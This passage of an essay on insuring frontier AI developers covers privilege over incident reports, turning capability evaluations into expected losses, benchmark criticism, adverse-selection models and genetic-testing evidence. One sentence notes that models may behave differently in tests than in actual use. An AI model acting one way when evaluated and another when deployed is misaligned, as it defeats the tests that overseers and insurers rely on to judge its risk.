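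Even that may not keep a report out of court. Two court rulings, including a 2020 decision over a data breach at the bank Capital One, made lawyers less confident of the protection. Many responded by not putting the findings in writing. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half usually told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

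Legal 500's *Data Protection and Cybersecurity* explains that several court rulings still support legal privilege for such reports, but that the outcome depends heavily on the facts. The law firm Baker Donelson warns that judges increasingly look at a report's true purpose, and that superficial involvement by a lawyer is often not enough. An AI developer would therefore find it hard to claim privilege for a routine evaluation before release, since it has an obvious business purpose.

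Insurers suffer from this secrecy too. Schwarcz and colleagues found that insurers virtually never receive written findings from investigators, even for attacks they cover. Instead, a lawyer usually answers their factual questions by phone. One broker described presentations at which lawyers would not let insurers photograph the slides. Lawyers were also more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, so the few reports that exist probably make companies look safer than they are.

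Insurers tolerate this partly because they would have to pay the damages if a report helped the other side win. They also fear losing customers if they demand more. Some admitted they wouldn't know what to do with a technical report. But insurers can get one if they insist, as one foreign insurer did by refusing to pay a claim until it saw the investigators' findings.

These investigations took place after an attack, whereas developers run most dangerous-capability evaluations before anything has gone wrong. Security assessments that companies commission in advance are a closer comparison, and the study found a milder effect there. Several lawyers said they toned down alarming language or tried to prevent negative assessments, and one told the testers to leave a terrible report as a draft. But most interviewees doubted that fear of lawsuits stops companies from testing. They thought the benefit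 of better security outweighed the small chance of a report turning up in court, though a few lawyers disagreed.

This evidence only partly supports Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models. If developers behave like these companies, they will still run the tests but write up the results more cautiously. The evidence is limited to what people told researchers about their own work. An AI developer that could face a $5 billion award also has more to fear from a single document, although the new laws in California and the EU give it less freedom to skip an assessment.

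Insurers sometimes have their own reasons not to look for weaknesses in a customer's systems. Joerg Proeve, who used to run operations at a cyber insurance firm, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that an insurer can face a claim itself if it finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it. He expects this problem to be worse with AI, because the weaknesses are harder to define and there is no patch to install. An insurer that saw a model break into a simulated power grid would have to decide whether to demand better safeguards, refuse cover, or provide cover and risk a claim against itself because it knew of the danger.

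### From a capability to an expected loss

Suppose the underwriter does receive the test result. It shows what the model can do, but the insurer needs to know how likely it is to pay a claim. A simple formula separates the two:

**chance of a covered loss = chance that the model has the capability × chance that the capability leads to a loss for which the developer is liable**

The formula assumes that this kind of loss can't happen without the capability. The second number combines everything else: whether criminals can access the model, whether the safeguards stop them, whether the attack works, and whether a court holds the developer responsible.

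Before a test, an underwriter might think there is a 20% chance that a new model can attack a power grid and, if it can, a 1% chance that this ability would lead to a covered loss within a year. The test then finds evidence of the ability, and the underwriter raises the first estimate to 90%. The table shows how this changes the expected loss on the $500 million policy if any covered loss uses up the whole limit. All the numbers are hypothetical.

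| Situation | Chance of the capability | Chance that it leads to a covered loss | Chance of a covered loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.2 | 1% | 0.2% | $1 million |
| After the test, same safeguards | 0.9 | 1% | 0.9% | $4.5 million |
| After the test, safeguards that halve the danger | 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.45% | $2.25 million |
| After the test, safeguards that cut it by nine-tenths | 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.09% | $450,000 |

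In the last row, the model looks far more capable than it did before the test, but the insurer's risk has fallen by more than half. Because the chance that the model has the capability has grown 4.5 times, the safeguards have to make a covered loss at least 4.5 times less likely to keep the risk from rising. An underwriter who sees only the capability test can't tell which of the last three rows applies.

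In 2026, Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to Mythos because of its reported ability to find software flaws, write code to exploit them and chain attacks together. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos performed strongly on offensive cyber tasks. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed comparably on the same tests, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). These results would support similar estimates of the two models' capabilities, but the likelihood of harm could still differ a great deal because far more people could try to misuse GPT-5.5.

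Anthropic's restrictions would not stop criminals from using GPT-5.5 instead. If they did and investigators traced the attack, the victims would have reason to sue OpenAI rather than Anthropic. Restricted access can therefore make Anthropic cheaper to insure without making a blackout much less likely. An insurer that covered both developers, or the power company, would gain little from the restrictions.

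The second number can also change while the model stays the same. Risk & Insurance cites data showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. A power company that used to have months to install a fix may now have less than a day. An underwriter's estimate of how often attacks succeed could therefore be out of date before the policy expires.

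A bad test result can also raise the second number by making a court more likely to hold the developer liable. Suppose the 1% is the product of a 2% chance of a blackout and a 50% chance that a court would hold the developer liable for it. If the families' lawyers can show that the developer knew about the danger from the test and did little about it, the chance of liability might rise to 80%. The second number would then be 1.6%, and the chance of a covered loss would rise from 0.9% to 1.44%. Good safeguards would lower the chance of a covered loss by making both the attack and a finding of negligence less likely.

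Testers can measure some safeguards directly, for example by counting how often a model refuses requests for attack code. But a refusal rate doesn't show whether thieves could copy the model or whether staff would notice a suspicious customer. Models may also behave differently in tests than in actual use.

### Gallagher Re's criticism of benchmarks

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published the insurance industry's most detailed criticism of AI testing, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, in June 2026. The report mainly concerns benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. Benchmarks mostly show how well models succeed at a fixed task. But Ed Pocock, the company's global head of cyber security, says that insurers want to know how models fail, how often they fail and whether many could fail together (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate,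 Gallagher Re warns*).

Many well-known benchmarks no longer separate good models from better ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific knowledge, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores about 98% on the programming test HumanEval. Risk & Insurance lists five further problems that Gallagher Re identified:

- A model with a high score can still invent facts or misread instructions.
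- Developers increasingly train models on the benchmark material itself, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
- Training for a narrow set of tests makes different companies' models more alike, so that they may share weaknesses.
- The tests don't show whether one fault could affect many policyholders at the same time.
- People can give a deployed model a practically infinite range of inputs, and fixed safeguards can't cover them all.

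These criticisms apply more to general benchmarks than to dangerous-capability evaluations. An insurer can learn little about the risk of a claim from a model's high score on a programming test, but a high score on a cyberattack test is evidence that the model could cause harm. If the developer had trained the model on the attack tasks, the test would probably overstate the danger, but overestimating danger is less costly for an insurer than underestimating it.

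Once every leading model passes the hardest attack test, the first number in the formula is close to 1 for all of them, and the insurer learns almost nothing more from repeating the test. Any difference in risk between the developers then comes from access, safeguards and the courts, which the test doesn't measure.

Shared faults are a problem for both kinds of test. Rosanes cites industry estimates that an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 caused $5 billion to $15 billion in losses. Testing one model at a time would not show an insurer whether an attack that gets past one developer's safeguards also works on its rivals' models. An insurer that covers several developers would need somebody to try the same attack on all of their models.

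Gallagher Re is also worried about models like Mythos that outsiders can't freely test. Pocock accepts that the restrictions reflect real concern about misuse, but argues that an insurer cannot meaningfully price a model's risk without an independent evaluation. Without one, he thinks insurers would charge extra for their uncertainty or treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety.

Mythos is an awkward example, because a government institute did test it. But an insurer can't choose the tests for a restricted model or send its own testers, so it has to rely on whatever the institute and the developer will share. Pocock's argument about price is also weaker for very large policies, such as the $2 billion one in the earlier example, because most of the premium pays for capital. An evaluation might have less influence on the price of such a policy than on whether the insurer sells it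 and which safeguards it requires first.

Gallagher Re wants testers to use realistic and hostile inputs and to repeat the tests as developers update their models. The cost may not be a serious obstacle. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, spent just under $5,000 to run its Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 4.6. That index measures general ability, and a realistic simulation of an attack on a power grid would presumably cost far more. But an insurer that stands to lose $500 million could afford a good deal of testing.

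Better tests would still have to predict losses. Proeve describes the evidence that an underwriter needs as a chain. A test score has to correlate with how often losses happen, then with how large they are, and the insurer has to be able to model the result across all its policies. He has not seen anyone demonstrate such a chain in public. Specialist insurers have plenty of scores: Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and AIUC puts systems through thousands of simulated attacks. But both sell cover for the systems that they evaluate, so Proeve doesn't regard their results as independent. (He advises insurers on new risks, and would probably benefit if they spent more on measuring them.)

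Most underwriters of AI policies instead ask about governance, such as who approves a new system and who supervises it. Proeve doubts that this is enough, because cyber insurers relied on similar questions until a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021 forced them to check the answers.

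## How can evaluation results cause adverse selection?

An insurer that asks only about governance may quote the same price to a safe developer and a dangerous one. This can work while the developers know no more about their risk than the insurer does. Once they have their own evaluation results, the safe developers can see that they are paying too much, and some may cancel their insurance.

### Five developers at one price

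Suppose five developers each face a possible loss of $1 billion. Four of them have a 0.5% chance of that loss in any year, which is an expected loss of $5 million. The fifth has a 2% chance, or $20 million. Each will pay up to 1.4 times its expected loss for full cover, because it prefers a known cost to a small chance of a ruinous one. (All the figures are hypothetical. The insurer pools these policies with enough other business to charge only the expected loss, and a test reveals a developer's true chance of a loss, which real capability tests can't do.)

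Before anyone tests, none of the five developers knows whether it is the dangerous one. Each has a one in five chance of being dangerous, so its expected loss is $8 million, and it would pay up to $11.2 million for cover. The insurer charges $8 million, so all five buy cover and the insurer breaks even on average.

Now each developer tests its models in private. The four safe ones learn that their expected loss is only $5 million, so they will pay no more than $7 million for cover. The price is higher than that, so they drop it. Only the dangerous developer stays insured. It costs the insurer $20 million a year, so the insurer raises the price to $20 million. The developer pays because the cover is worth up to $28 million to it.

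No lower price would work. At $7 million, all five developers would buy, but the insurer would collect $35 million and expect to pay out $40 million. At any price between $7 million and $20 million, only one would buy, and the insurer would still lose money. The other four therefore go without cover, although an insurer that could tell them apart from the fifth would sell to each for $6 million.

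George Akerlof shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for explaining adverse selection. When buyers can't tell good cars from bad, sellers of bad cars can crowd out sellers of good ones (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001). In insurance, by contrast, the buyer of the policy knows more than the seller.

The collapse depends on the numbers. The four safe developers would stay at $8 million if they were willing to pay 1.6 times their expected loss. They would also stay if the fifth developer had a 1% chance of a loss instead of 2%, because the shared price would be $6 million. If the group had ten developers and only one was dangerous, the price would be $6.5 million and nobody would leave. A market with only a few developers is fragile because one dangerous developer has a large effect on the average.

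Capital costs make the market less vulnerable to adverse selection. If the insurer had to hold the full $1 billion behind each policy, an 8% return for its investors would add $80 million to each price. The shared price would then be $88 million, while a safe developer priced on its own would pay $85 million. A company willing to pay $85 million would probably not leave over an extra $3 million. Adverse selection is therefore a bigger threat to policies that insurers can pool well than to very large ones, where the cost of capital may put off every buyer.

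### Why test at all?

Developers might agree not to test, to keep private testing from ruining the market, but each would have a reason to break the agreement. Hoy and Polborn (1998), in *The Value of Genetic Information in the Life Insurance Market*, prove that a buyer will always take a free test if insurers can't find out about it, because the test helps the buyer decide how much cover to get without changing the price the buyer faces.

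In the example, a developer would pay at most 1.4 times its expected loss to avoid being uninsured, so we can treat that amount as the cost of going without cover. A developer that tests in secret while the price is still $8 million has an 80% chance of finding that it is safe. It then drops its cover and bears a cost of $7 million instead of $8 million. If it finds that it is dangerous, it keeps the $8 million policy, which is now priced below its expected loss. Testing in secret therefore lowers its average cost from $8 million to $7.2 million.

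When all five developers test, the price of insurance rises to $20 million, and a developer's average cost before it knows its result is $9.6 million. Each developer gains $800,000 if it alone tests but loses $1.6 million if they all do. Refusing to test while the others do wouldn't help, because the developer would find $20 million too expensive and go uninsured, at a cost of $11.2 million.

Hoy and Polborn also describe a more hopeful case, in which a test brings in buyers who had stayed out and who may be safer than the existing customers. For example, suppose an insurer covers only the dangerous developer, at $20 million. Another developer thinks its chance of a loss is 0.5% and doesn't buy. A test then shows that the chance is 1.5%. This developer will now pay up to $21 million, so it buys cover, and the average expected loss falls to $17.5 million. Since developers hold little cover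 for catastrophes today, an evaluation that shows more risk than they expected could increase the number of buyers, and even lower the price if the new buyers are less dangerous than the existing ones.

### Offering a choice of policies

An insurer that can't see the test results can try to infer them from the cover developers buy. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) studied insurers that offer several combinations of price and cover. In their model, high-risk buyers choose full cover at a high price, and low-risk buyers choose partial cover at a low price.

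In the example, the insurer could offer developers a choice of $1 billion of cover for $20 million or $300 million of cover for $1.5 million. If the value of cover is proportional to its amount, the dangerous developer gains $8 million from the full policy and $6.9 million from the small one, compared with having no insurance, so it chooses the full policy. Each safe developer chooses the small policy and gains $600,000. If the small policy instead provided $400 million of cover for $2 million, the dangerous developer would switch to it, and the insurer would lose money.

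This preserves part of the market, but only by leaving the safe developers with less than a third of the cover they want. If one of them caused a disaster with $1 billion in losses, insurance would cover only $300 million.

The scheme also requires that no developer hold several small policies. If the dangerous developer could buy three of them from different insurers, it would have $900 million of cover for only $4.5 million. *Equilibrium in a Competitive Insurance Market Under Adverse Selection with Endogenous Information*, a working paper, points out that insurers can enforce this condition only if they know about every contract a buyer holds. AI developers already combine policies from several insurers. A clause forbidding other cover would prevent such combinations, but it would also limit each developer to what one insurer would sell, which is a serious drawback when the loss could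 be in the billions.

Rothschild and Stiglitz's model may also produce no stable outcome. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, in *Revisiting Rothschild-Stiglitz*, let insurers and buyers decide what to reveal about their contracts, and find that a stable outcome always exists. In that outcome, everyone buys the same policy at the average price, in the amount the safe buyers prefer, and the dangerous buyers add more cover at their own higher price. The safe developers in the example would want none of the shared policy and would again be uninsured, because $1 billion of cover costs $8 million at the average price and is worth only $7 million to them.

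### Showing the insurer the results

If the insurer can instead see every test result, it charges the four safe developers $5 million each and the dangerous one $20 million. All five buy coverage, and the insurer breaks even.

Private test results let developers know more about their own risk than the insurer does, which drives the safe ones out of the insurance market. Disclosing the results to the insurer removes that advantage, but a developer that expects to disclose a bad result may decide not to test.

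A developer may avoid the test because it turns a known premium into a gamble. An untested developer pays $8 million, while one that tests has an 80% chance of paying $5 million and a 20% chance of paying $20 million. The average is still $8 million, so a risk-averse developer would rather not test. Economists usually trace this reasoning to Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). The argument implies that a test with disclosed results makes buyers worse off if nobody can reduce the risk.

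A fourfold increase in premium could make health insurance unaffordable for a family, but a frontier developer would hardly notice it. Economists often assume that a buyer twice as rich minds losing a given sum half as much (logarithmic utility). Under this assumption, a developer with about $2 billion in assets would pay roughly 1.4 times its expected loss to insure against losing $1 billion, as in the example. It would pay only about $9,000 to avoid uncertainty about its premium, because even the highest premium would take 1% of its assets, whereas the possible $1 billion loss would take half.

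A large developer therefore has little reason to avoid testing for fear of a higher premium, but it has more reason if it fears that the insurer will refuse to sell it any cover.

### Can a developer keep quiet?

When disclosure is voluntary, a developer may be unable to hide a bad test result by staying silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why in 1981. Safe companies have a reason to prove that they are safe, so an insurer will treat silence as a bad sign.

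Suppose five developers have expected losses of $2 million, $4 million, $6 million, $8 million and $20 million. If none of them disclose their evaluation results, the insurer charges each the average, $8 million. The three safest can pay less by showing their results, so they do. The average for the remaining two is now $14 million, so the developer with an expected loss of $8 million shows its results too. Only the most dangerous developer still hasn't disclosed, and the insurer charges it $20 million without having seen its results.

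This works only if the insurer can check the results and knows that the developer has run a test. Suppose half of all developers have tested and the insurer can't tell which, with four safe developers for every dangerous one as before. Out of ten developers, four have good results and show them. The other six say nothing. Five of these have not tested and have an expected loss of $8 million each, and one is hiding a bad result and has an expected loss of $20 million. The insurer has to charge each of the six the average, $10 million. The dangerous developer then pays half its expected loss, and each untested developer pays $2 million more than its expected loss.

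The largest developers can't easily claim to have no evaluation results, because laws in California and the EU require them to assess their models. An insurer can safely assume that the results exist. But a developer could still run ten versions of a test and show the insurer only the best result, which would mislead an insurer that didn't know about the other nine.

Disclosure can also hurt a safe developer, because its report could reveal trade secrets or help someone suing it over a different model. In the original example, a safe developer that can't prove its safety goes uninsured, which costs it the equivalent of $7 million. If it can prove its safety, it pays $5 million for insurance, so it gains only $2 million by disclosing. If its lawyers think that showing the report would cost more than that, it will stay silent and uninsured, and an insurer that takes silence as a sign of danger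 will misjudge it.

### Can it pay not to know?

A developer could try to avoid the problem by proving that it has never run the test. The insurer would then charge it $8 million, because the developer would know no more about its risk than the insurer does. Doherty and Thistle (1996) find in *Adverse selection with endogenous information in insurance markets* that private information is sure to be worth having only if insurers can't see who has it, or if buyers can hide that they have it. If insurers can tell which developers have run the test, developers may therefore prefer not to run it, because the result could raise their premium.

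It is difficult for a company to prove that it doesn't know a test result, because it would have to show that none of its engineers, and no outside evaluator, had run the test. Choosing not to test might also be a sign of risk, since developers often have a hunch about what their models can do, and those that most fear the result have the strongest reason not to test. An insurer that suspects this would charge untested developers more than $8 million, much as it charges more to developers that disclose nothing.

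Ignorance of an evaluation result is wasteful when the result would help a developer prevent harm. Suppose the dangerous developer can spend $3 million a year on safeguards that cut its chance of a loss from 2% to 1%. Its expected loss falls by $10 million, so it saves $7 million after paying for the safeguards. Each developer has a 20% chance of being the dangerous one, so ignorance wastes an average of $1.4 million per developer.

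An untested developer won't buy the safeguards as a precaution, because they would cost $3 million and have only a 20% chance of saving it $10 million. Testing and disclosing the result lowers its average cost from $8 million to $6.6 million, including what it spends on safeguards.

*Genetic testing with primary prevention and moral hazard* (Bardey and De Donder, 2012) shows that the value of a test depends on the cost of prevention in an unexpected way. In its model, buyers choose whether to test but must show insurers the results, and prevention helps only high-risk buyers. The table applies that reasoning to the five developers, assuming the insurer can see whether a developer has the safeguards.

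| Yearly cost of the safeguards | What an untested developer does | Average value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Installs them | $0.8 million |
| $2 million | Could go either way | $1.6 million |
| $3 million | Does without them | $1.4 million |
| $6 million | Does without them | $0.8 million |
| $10 million or more | Does without them | Nothing |

When safeguards are cheap, every developer installs them without a test, so testing helps only by letting safe developers stop paying for them. When safeguards cost more than the harm they prevent, no developer installs them, whatever the result. The test is most useful between these extremes. Bardey and De Donder conclude that people will test only if prevention is neither very cheap nor very expensive, because otherwise the gamble over the premium outweighs the benefit. A large developer that would pay only $9,000 to avoid the gamble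 would have a reason to test in nearly every row of the table.

Now suppose the insurer refuses to cover any developer with a bad result, even one that installs the $3 million safeguards. The dangerous developer then pays for the safeguards and also bears its remaining risk itself, which costs it the equivalent of $14 million. The average cost of testing rises from $6.6 million to $7.4 million, only $600,000 less than the $8 million an untested developer pays. A delayed release, or a result that helps victims win a negligence case, could easily cost more than that difference. If no safeguards would help, testing costs $9.6 million on average, and the developer is better off not testing.

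Bardey and De Donder also look at precautions that the insurer can't see. A fully insured developer has little reason to pay for these, so the insurer has to leave part of the loss uncovered. If the safeguards cost $1 million and only expected losses count, a developer that knows it is dangerous will install them if it would have to pay at least $100 million of the loss itself. An untested developer has only a 20% chance of needing them, so it would have to bear at least $500 million. An untested developer may therefore get much less cover than a tested one, which gives it another reason to test. In their model, hidden precautions can even lead buyers to take a test that they would otherwise refuse.

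Insurers may also prefer that buyers remain ignorant of their risk. Lagerlöf, an economist at the University of Copenhagen, studied a model in which every policy leaves the buyer partly uninsured because this discourages buyers from learning their risk. In this model, cheaper tests can hurt both buyers and insurers. Insurers' shortage of capital is a simpler explanation for the low limits on AI policies, but the model is a reason not to assume that cheaper evaluations will lead to more cover.

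If an untested developer causes a blackout that $3 million of safeguards could have prevented, some of the losses fall on victims whom neither the developer nor its insurer compensates. The $1.4 million figure leaves out those losses, so it understates the waste.

In *Endogenous information, adverse selection, and prevention*, Peter, Richter and Thistle (2017) compare four sets of rules for genetic tests, weighing the benefits of better prevention against the risk of having premiums depend on the result. In their model, a duty to disclose results ranks best and a ban on insurers using them ranks worst. This ranking assumes that people choose whether to get tested. If the law requires an AI developer to run certain tests, a duty to disclose could only discourage it from running additional ones.

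### Why insurers refuse whole groups

In the five-developer example, the dangerous company can still buy cover for $20 million. Real insurers often refuse to cover certain customers at any price. *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren, 2013) reports that the four largest American health insurers rejected one in seven individual applications between 2007 and 2009. In long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and similar help, 12% to 23% of 65-year-olds had conditions that would rule them out.

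This is puzzling because high risk alone is no reason to refuse someone when an insurer could charge them more. Among people whom long-term care insurers would reject, fewer than a quarter on average enter a nursing home within five years.

Hendren's explanation is that these people know too much that the insurer doesn't. An insurer can see from medical records that someone has had a stroke, but it can't easily tell whether her children will look after her or whether she will keep up with her physiotherapy. If the insurer sets one price for all stroke patients, those with helpful children find it too high and leave. The insurer then raises the price, the next safest leave, and this continues until no price would cover the claims of the people willing to pay it.

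He measures the problem with what he calls an implicit tax. It is the extra amount that a buyer would have to pay in order to share a policy with everyone whose risk is at least as high:

**implicit tax = (odds of a loss at the average risk of everyone at least as risky ÷ the buyer's own odds of a loss) − 1**

The odds of a loss are the chance of a loss divided by the chance of no loss. In the example, a safe developer's risk is 0.5%, and the average risk among all developers at least as risky, including itself, is 0.8%. The odds at that average are about 60% higher than the developer's own odds, so the implicit tax is about 60%. The developer is willing to pay only 40% more than its expected loss, so it leaves the insurance market.

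Trade stops when no buyer is willing to pay the implicit tax. In the simplest version of Hendren's theory, this can happen only if some buyers are almost certain to have a loss, because otherwise the riskiest buyer could get a policy at its own fair price. But he shows that this requirement disappears if insurers can't afford to design a separate policy for every few customers. This could matter for AI because an insurer may not think it worthwhile to write a policy for a single dangerous developer, particularly if it suspects that any developer who accepts the price knows its risk is higher than the price reflects.

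Hendren tested the theory with a long-running American survey that asks older people to estimate their chances of events such as entering a nursing home. He compared their answers with what later happened to them, and used insurers' underwriting guidelines to identify who would have been rejected. For people insurers would reject, the answers helped predict the outcome even after he controlled for what an insurer could observe. He found no clear sign of such private knowledge among those who could buy cover.

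He estimates that the rejected groups would have to accept an implicit tax of 82% for long-term care insurance, 66% for disability insurance and 42% for life insurance before a market could exist. Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024), in *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, summarise his range as 7% to 35% in working markets and 43% to 83% in collapsed ones. The example's 60% is within the range for collapsed markets, which shows only that the hypothetical numbers are not extreme. Nobody can calculate the tax for real developers without knowing what each privately believes about its risk.

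In Hendren's summary, there is one way to be healthy and many unobservable ways to be sick. Frontier developers could resemble the patients whom insurers reject. An insurer can learn from public tests that a model is good at attacking computer networks, but only the developer knows how many suspicious accounts its staff have missed, which tests it has not published and what it plans to release in six months.

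If adverse selection is why insurers offer developers so little catastrophe cover, showing insurers more evaluation results could increase the amount on sale. Disclosure would achieve much less if the main reason is a shortage of capital. The evidence for a capital shortage is much stronger for the largest policies. Many insurers can afford a $50 million policy, so developers' private knowledge could better explain a refusal to sell one.

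Hendren's work also shows why adverse selection is hard to detect. Researchers usually look for it by checking whether people with more insurance make more claims, but this misses the people insurers turned away. A low rate of claims on AI policies might therefore mean that insurers refused the companies with the worst undisclosed evaluation results.

### When safer companies buy more cover

Private knowledge doesn't always drive safe buyers out of the market. Cautious people may be both more willing to buy insurance and more careful, which would make an insurer's customers safer than average. The economists David de Meza and David Webb developed this idea, called advantageous selection.

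In 2006, Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found that people had private knowledge about their chances of entering a nursing home, yet those with long-term care insurance were not more likely to enter one. They concluded that cautious, low-risk buyers were offsetting the high-risk ones. Hendren disagrees. He finds that only people whom insurers would have rejected had this private knowledge, so the rejections alone could explain the result.

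Trout expects a winner's curse, in which the leading developers are those that most underestimate the danger. This could produce advantageous selection among AI developers. If the dangerous developer in the example believes its chance of a loss is 0.3% instead of 2%, it will pay at most $4.2 million for cover. The insurer can then sell to the four safe developers at $5 million each without attracting the dangerous one.

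This would benefit the insurer but not the public, because the only developer without cover would be the one most likely to cause a catastrophe. Disclosure to the insurer wouldn't help, because if the insurer saw the evidence and quoted $20 million, the overconfident developer would be even less willing to buy.

Trout says the compulsory insurance he favours would also eliminate adverse selection, because no developer could leave. In the example, all five developers would have to pay $8 million. Each safe developer would pay $3 million more than its expected losses, giving the dangerous one a total subsidy of $12 million. The safe developers would have good reason to object, and the dangerous one would have less reason to become safer, unless the insurer could charge it more.

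### Evidence from companies that use AI

In a survey for the Geneva Association, Jia and colleagues found a pattern they describe as "suggesting potential adverse selection". In February 2025 they questioned people at companies that used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years. Companies that used AI more often, or had suffered severe failures with it, showed more demand for AI cover. Frequent minor failures did not necessarily increase demand.

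The survey is weak evidence of adverse selection, because a company that uses AI every day has more to insure than one that uses it once a month and reasonably wants more cover. The insurer can ask how often the company uses AI and charge accordingly. Adverse selection would require the company to know something about its risk that the insurer can't find out or isn't allowed to use. A serious past failure comes closer to meeting that condition if the company kept it quiet, but the survey didn't examine whether insurers knew about the failures or whether the same companies went on to have more losses.

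The survey also measured stated demand rather than actual purchases. More than two-thirds of respondents said they would pay at least 10% more for insurance that covered generative AI. Jia and colleagues call this figure surprisingly high and advise readers to treat it with caution. The respondents were AI users, who face different losses from a frontier developer.

The survey therefore doesn't measure whether developers avoid dangerous-capability evaluations or withhold the results from insurers, or how either would affect the price of cover. The economic models explain how such behaviour could damage the market, but they contain no data on AI developers. The closest evidence is the cybersecurity interviews by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, which suggest that insurers should worry more about unwritten findings than cancelled tests.

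## Do people who know their genetic risk buy more insurance?

Genetic testing provides the kind of data that economists lack for AI developers, because researchers can check whether people who learn that they are at high risk buy more cover. A person whose insurer can't see their test result is in much the same position as the five developers in the earlier example.

### Huntington disease

A single inherited mutation causes Huntington disease, which gradually impairs movement, memory and mood. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. A test available since 1993 can show for certain whether they carry it, and a carrier will develop the disease unless they die of something else first. Between 70% and 80% of patients eventually enter a nursing home, where they stay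 for about six years on average.

Long-term care insurance is a bargain for people who carry the Huntington disease mutation. In *Genetic Adverse Selection*, Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) calculated that an ordinary buyer gets back about 82 cents for each dollar of premium. A 40-year-old with a 50% risk of Huntington disease can expect $2.40, and someone known to have the mutation almost $4. The application forms they reviewed asked whether the applicant already had the disease, but not whether a parent had it or what a genetic test had found. Someone with the mutation who was still healthy could therefore buy a policy at the normal price without lying.

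To find out whether people did so, Oster and colleagues used a study of about 1,000 people at risk of the disease in the United States and Canada. None had taken the test or shown symptoms when they joined. From 1999, interviewers asked them about their insurance roughly every nine months. Over the following years, 91 of them took the test on their own initiative. The comparison group was Americans aged 65 or under from a large national survey.

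| Group (people without clear symptoms) | Share with long-term care insurance | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 9.9% | 5,980 people |
| At risk, not tested | 24.8% | 2,436 interviews |
| Tested, carries the mutation | 49.2% | 71 interviews |
| Tested, does not carry it | 18.8% | 32 interviews |

The figure of nearly 50% applies only to people who knew from a test that they were carriers. Among untested people at risk, it was about 25%.

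The general population survey is an imperfect comparison because its respondents were 58 on average, while the people at risk were about 41. Older people own more of this insurance, so the age difference probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. When Oster and colleagues weighted the survey to match the younger group, ownership in the general population fell to 8.2%.

The fairest comparison is between carriers and non-carriers who took the test, because all of them chose to find out and chance decided who had inherited the mutation. The gap is 30 percentage points, but it is based on very few people, some of whom were interviewed several times. A simple comparison gives a p-value of 0.003, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. After Oster and colleagues adjusted for age, income and other differences, and allowed for the repeat interviews, the p-value was 0.06, just above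 the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

They also had to infer the test results, which the study had not yet released. They counted people as carriers if a doctor later saw probable signs of the disease or if they later put their own chance of having the mutation at 100%, and as non-carriers if they put it at 0%. They could infer a result for 67 of the 91, and they suspect that most of the other 24 had tested negative. After the same adjustments, insurance was about as common among those 24 as among untested people, so counting them as non-carriers would not have closed the gap.

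The timing supports the idea that people acted on their results. Before taking the test, future testers were only about 3 percentage points more likely to have insurance than other people at risk, a difference that could easily be chance. Afterwards, carriers were 47 points more likely to have it than untested people. (This estimate is even less precise, because it leaves out the interview at which people first reported the test.)

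Surprisingly, though, about half of the known carriers had not bought a policy that would return almost four times its price. Oster and colleagues suggest that some expected Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes, to pay for their care. Others may have wrongly believed that insurers would reject them. Economic models usually assume that buyers act on everything they know, but many of these people did not.

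### How few informed buyers can break a market

Oster and colleagues then modeled what would happen if more people knew their genetic risk. In the model, a single insurer sells one policy, which pays up to $100 a day for at most four years. Most people have no special knowledge of their risk, but a small share know that they will almost certainly need care. The insurer can't tell the two groups apart, so it charges everyone the same price, chosen to maximize its profit.

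The model requires an estimate of how many people in each group would buy at each price. Oster and colleagues based this estimate on the three groups they had observed: the general population, people with a 50% risk, and known carriers. They also assumed that nobody would buy a policy that returned less than 60 cents per dollar, because this made the model's prices and sales roughly match the real ones.

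| Share of people who know they are high-risk | Yearly premium | High-risk people who buy | Other people who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1,360 | 34.5% | 6.5% |
| 1.5% | $1,405 | 32.3% | 5.5% |
| 2.5% | $1,435 | 31.3% | 4.9% |
| 3% | $5,120 | 6.7% | 0% |

At first the insurer makes enough money from ordinary customers to cover its losses on the high-risk ones. It can raise the price a little as the high-risk group grows, but each increase drives away more ordinary customers. When the high-risk group reaches somewhere between 2.5% and 3%, the insurer makes more money by giving up the ordinary customers and charging the high-risk group nearly the full cost of their care.

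Even a 3% share of high-risk people matters, because they are much more eager to buy insurance. In the row where they make up 2.5% of the population, they account for about 14% of policyholders.

The real share was far below the threshold when Oster and colleagues wrote. The Huntington mutation affects about 0.01% of people. The researchers estimated that even if everyone eligible took the available tests for four diseases that worry long-term care insurers, only about 0.1% of the population would learn they were high-risk. Better tests for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, which are much more common, could bring the share close to the threshold.

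The threshold at which the market would change is uncertain. It would be between 3% and 5% if some people would still buy a policy that returned only 40 cents per dollar. The model also assumes that people at risk of other diseases would behave like families with Huntington disease, who have often watched a parent go through years of care. Oster and colleagues call this part of their work much more speculative than their findings on who owns insurance.

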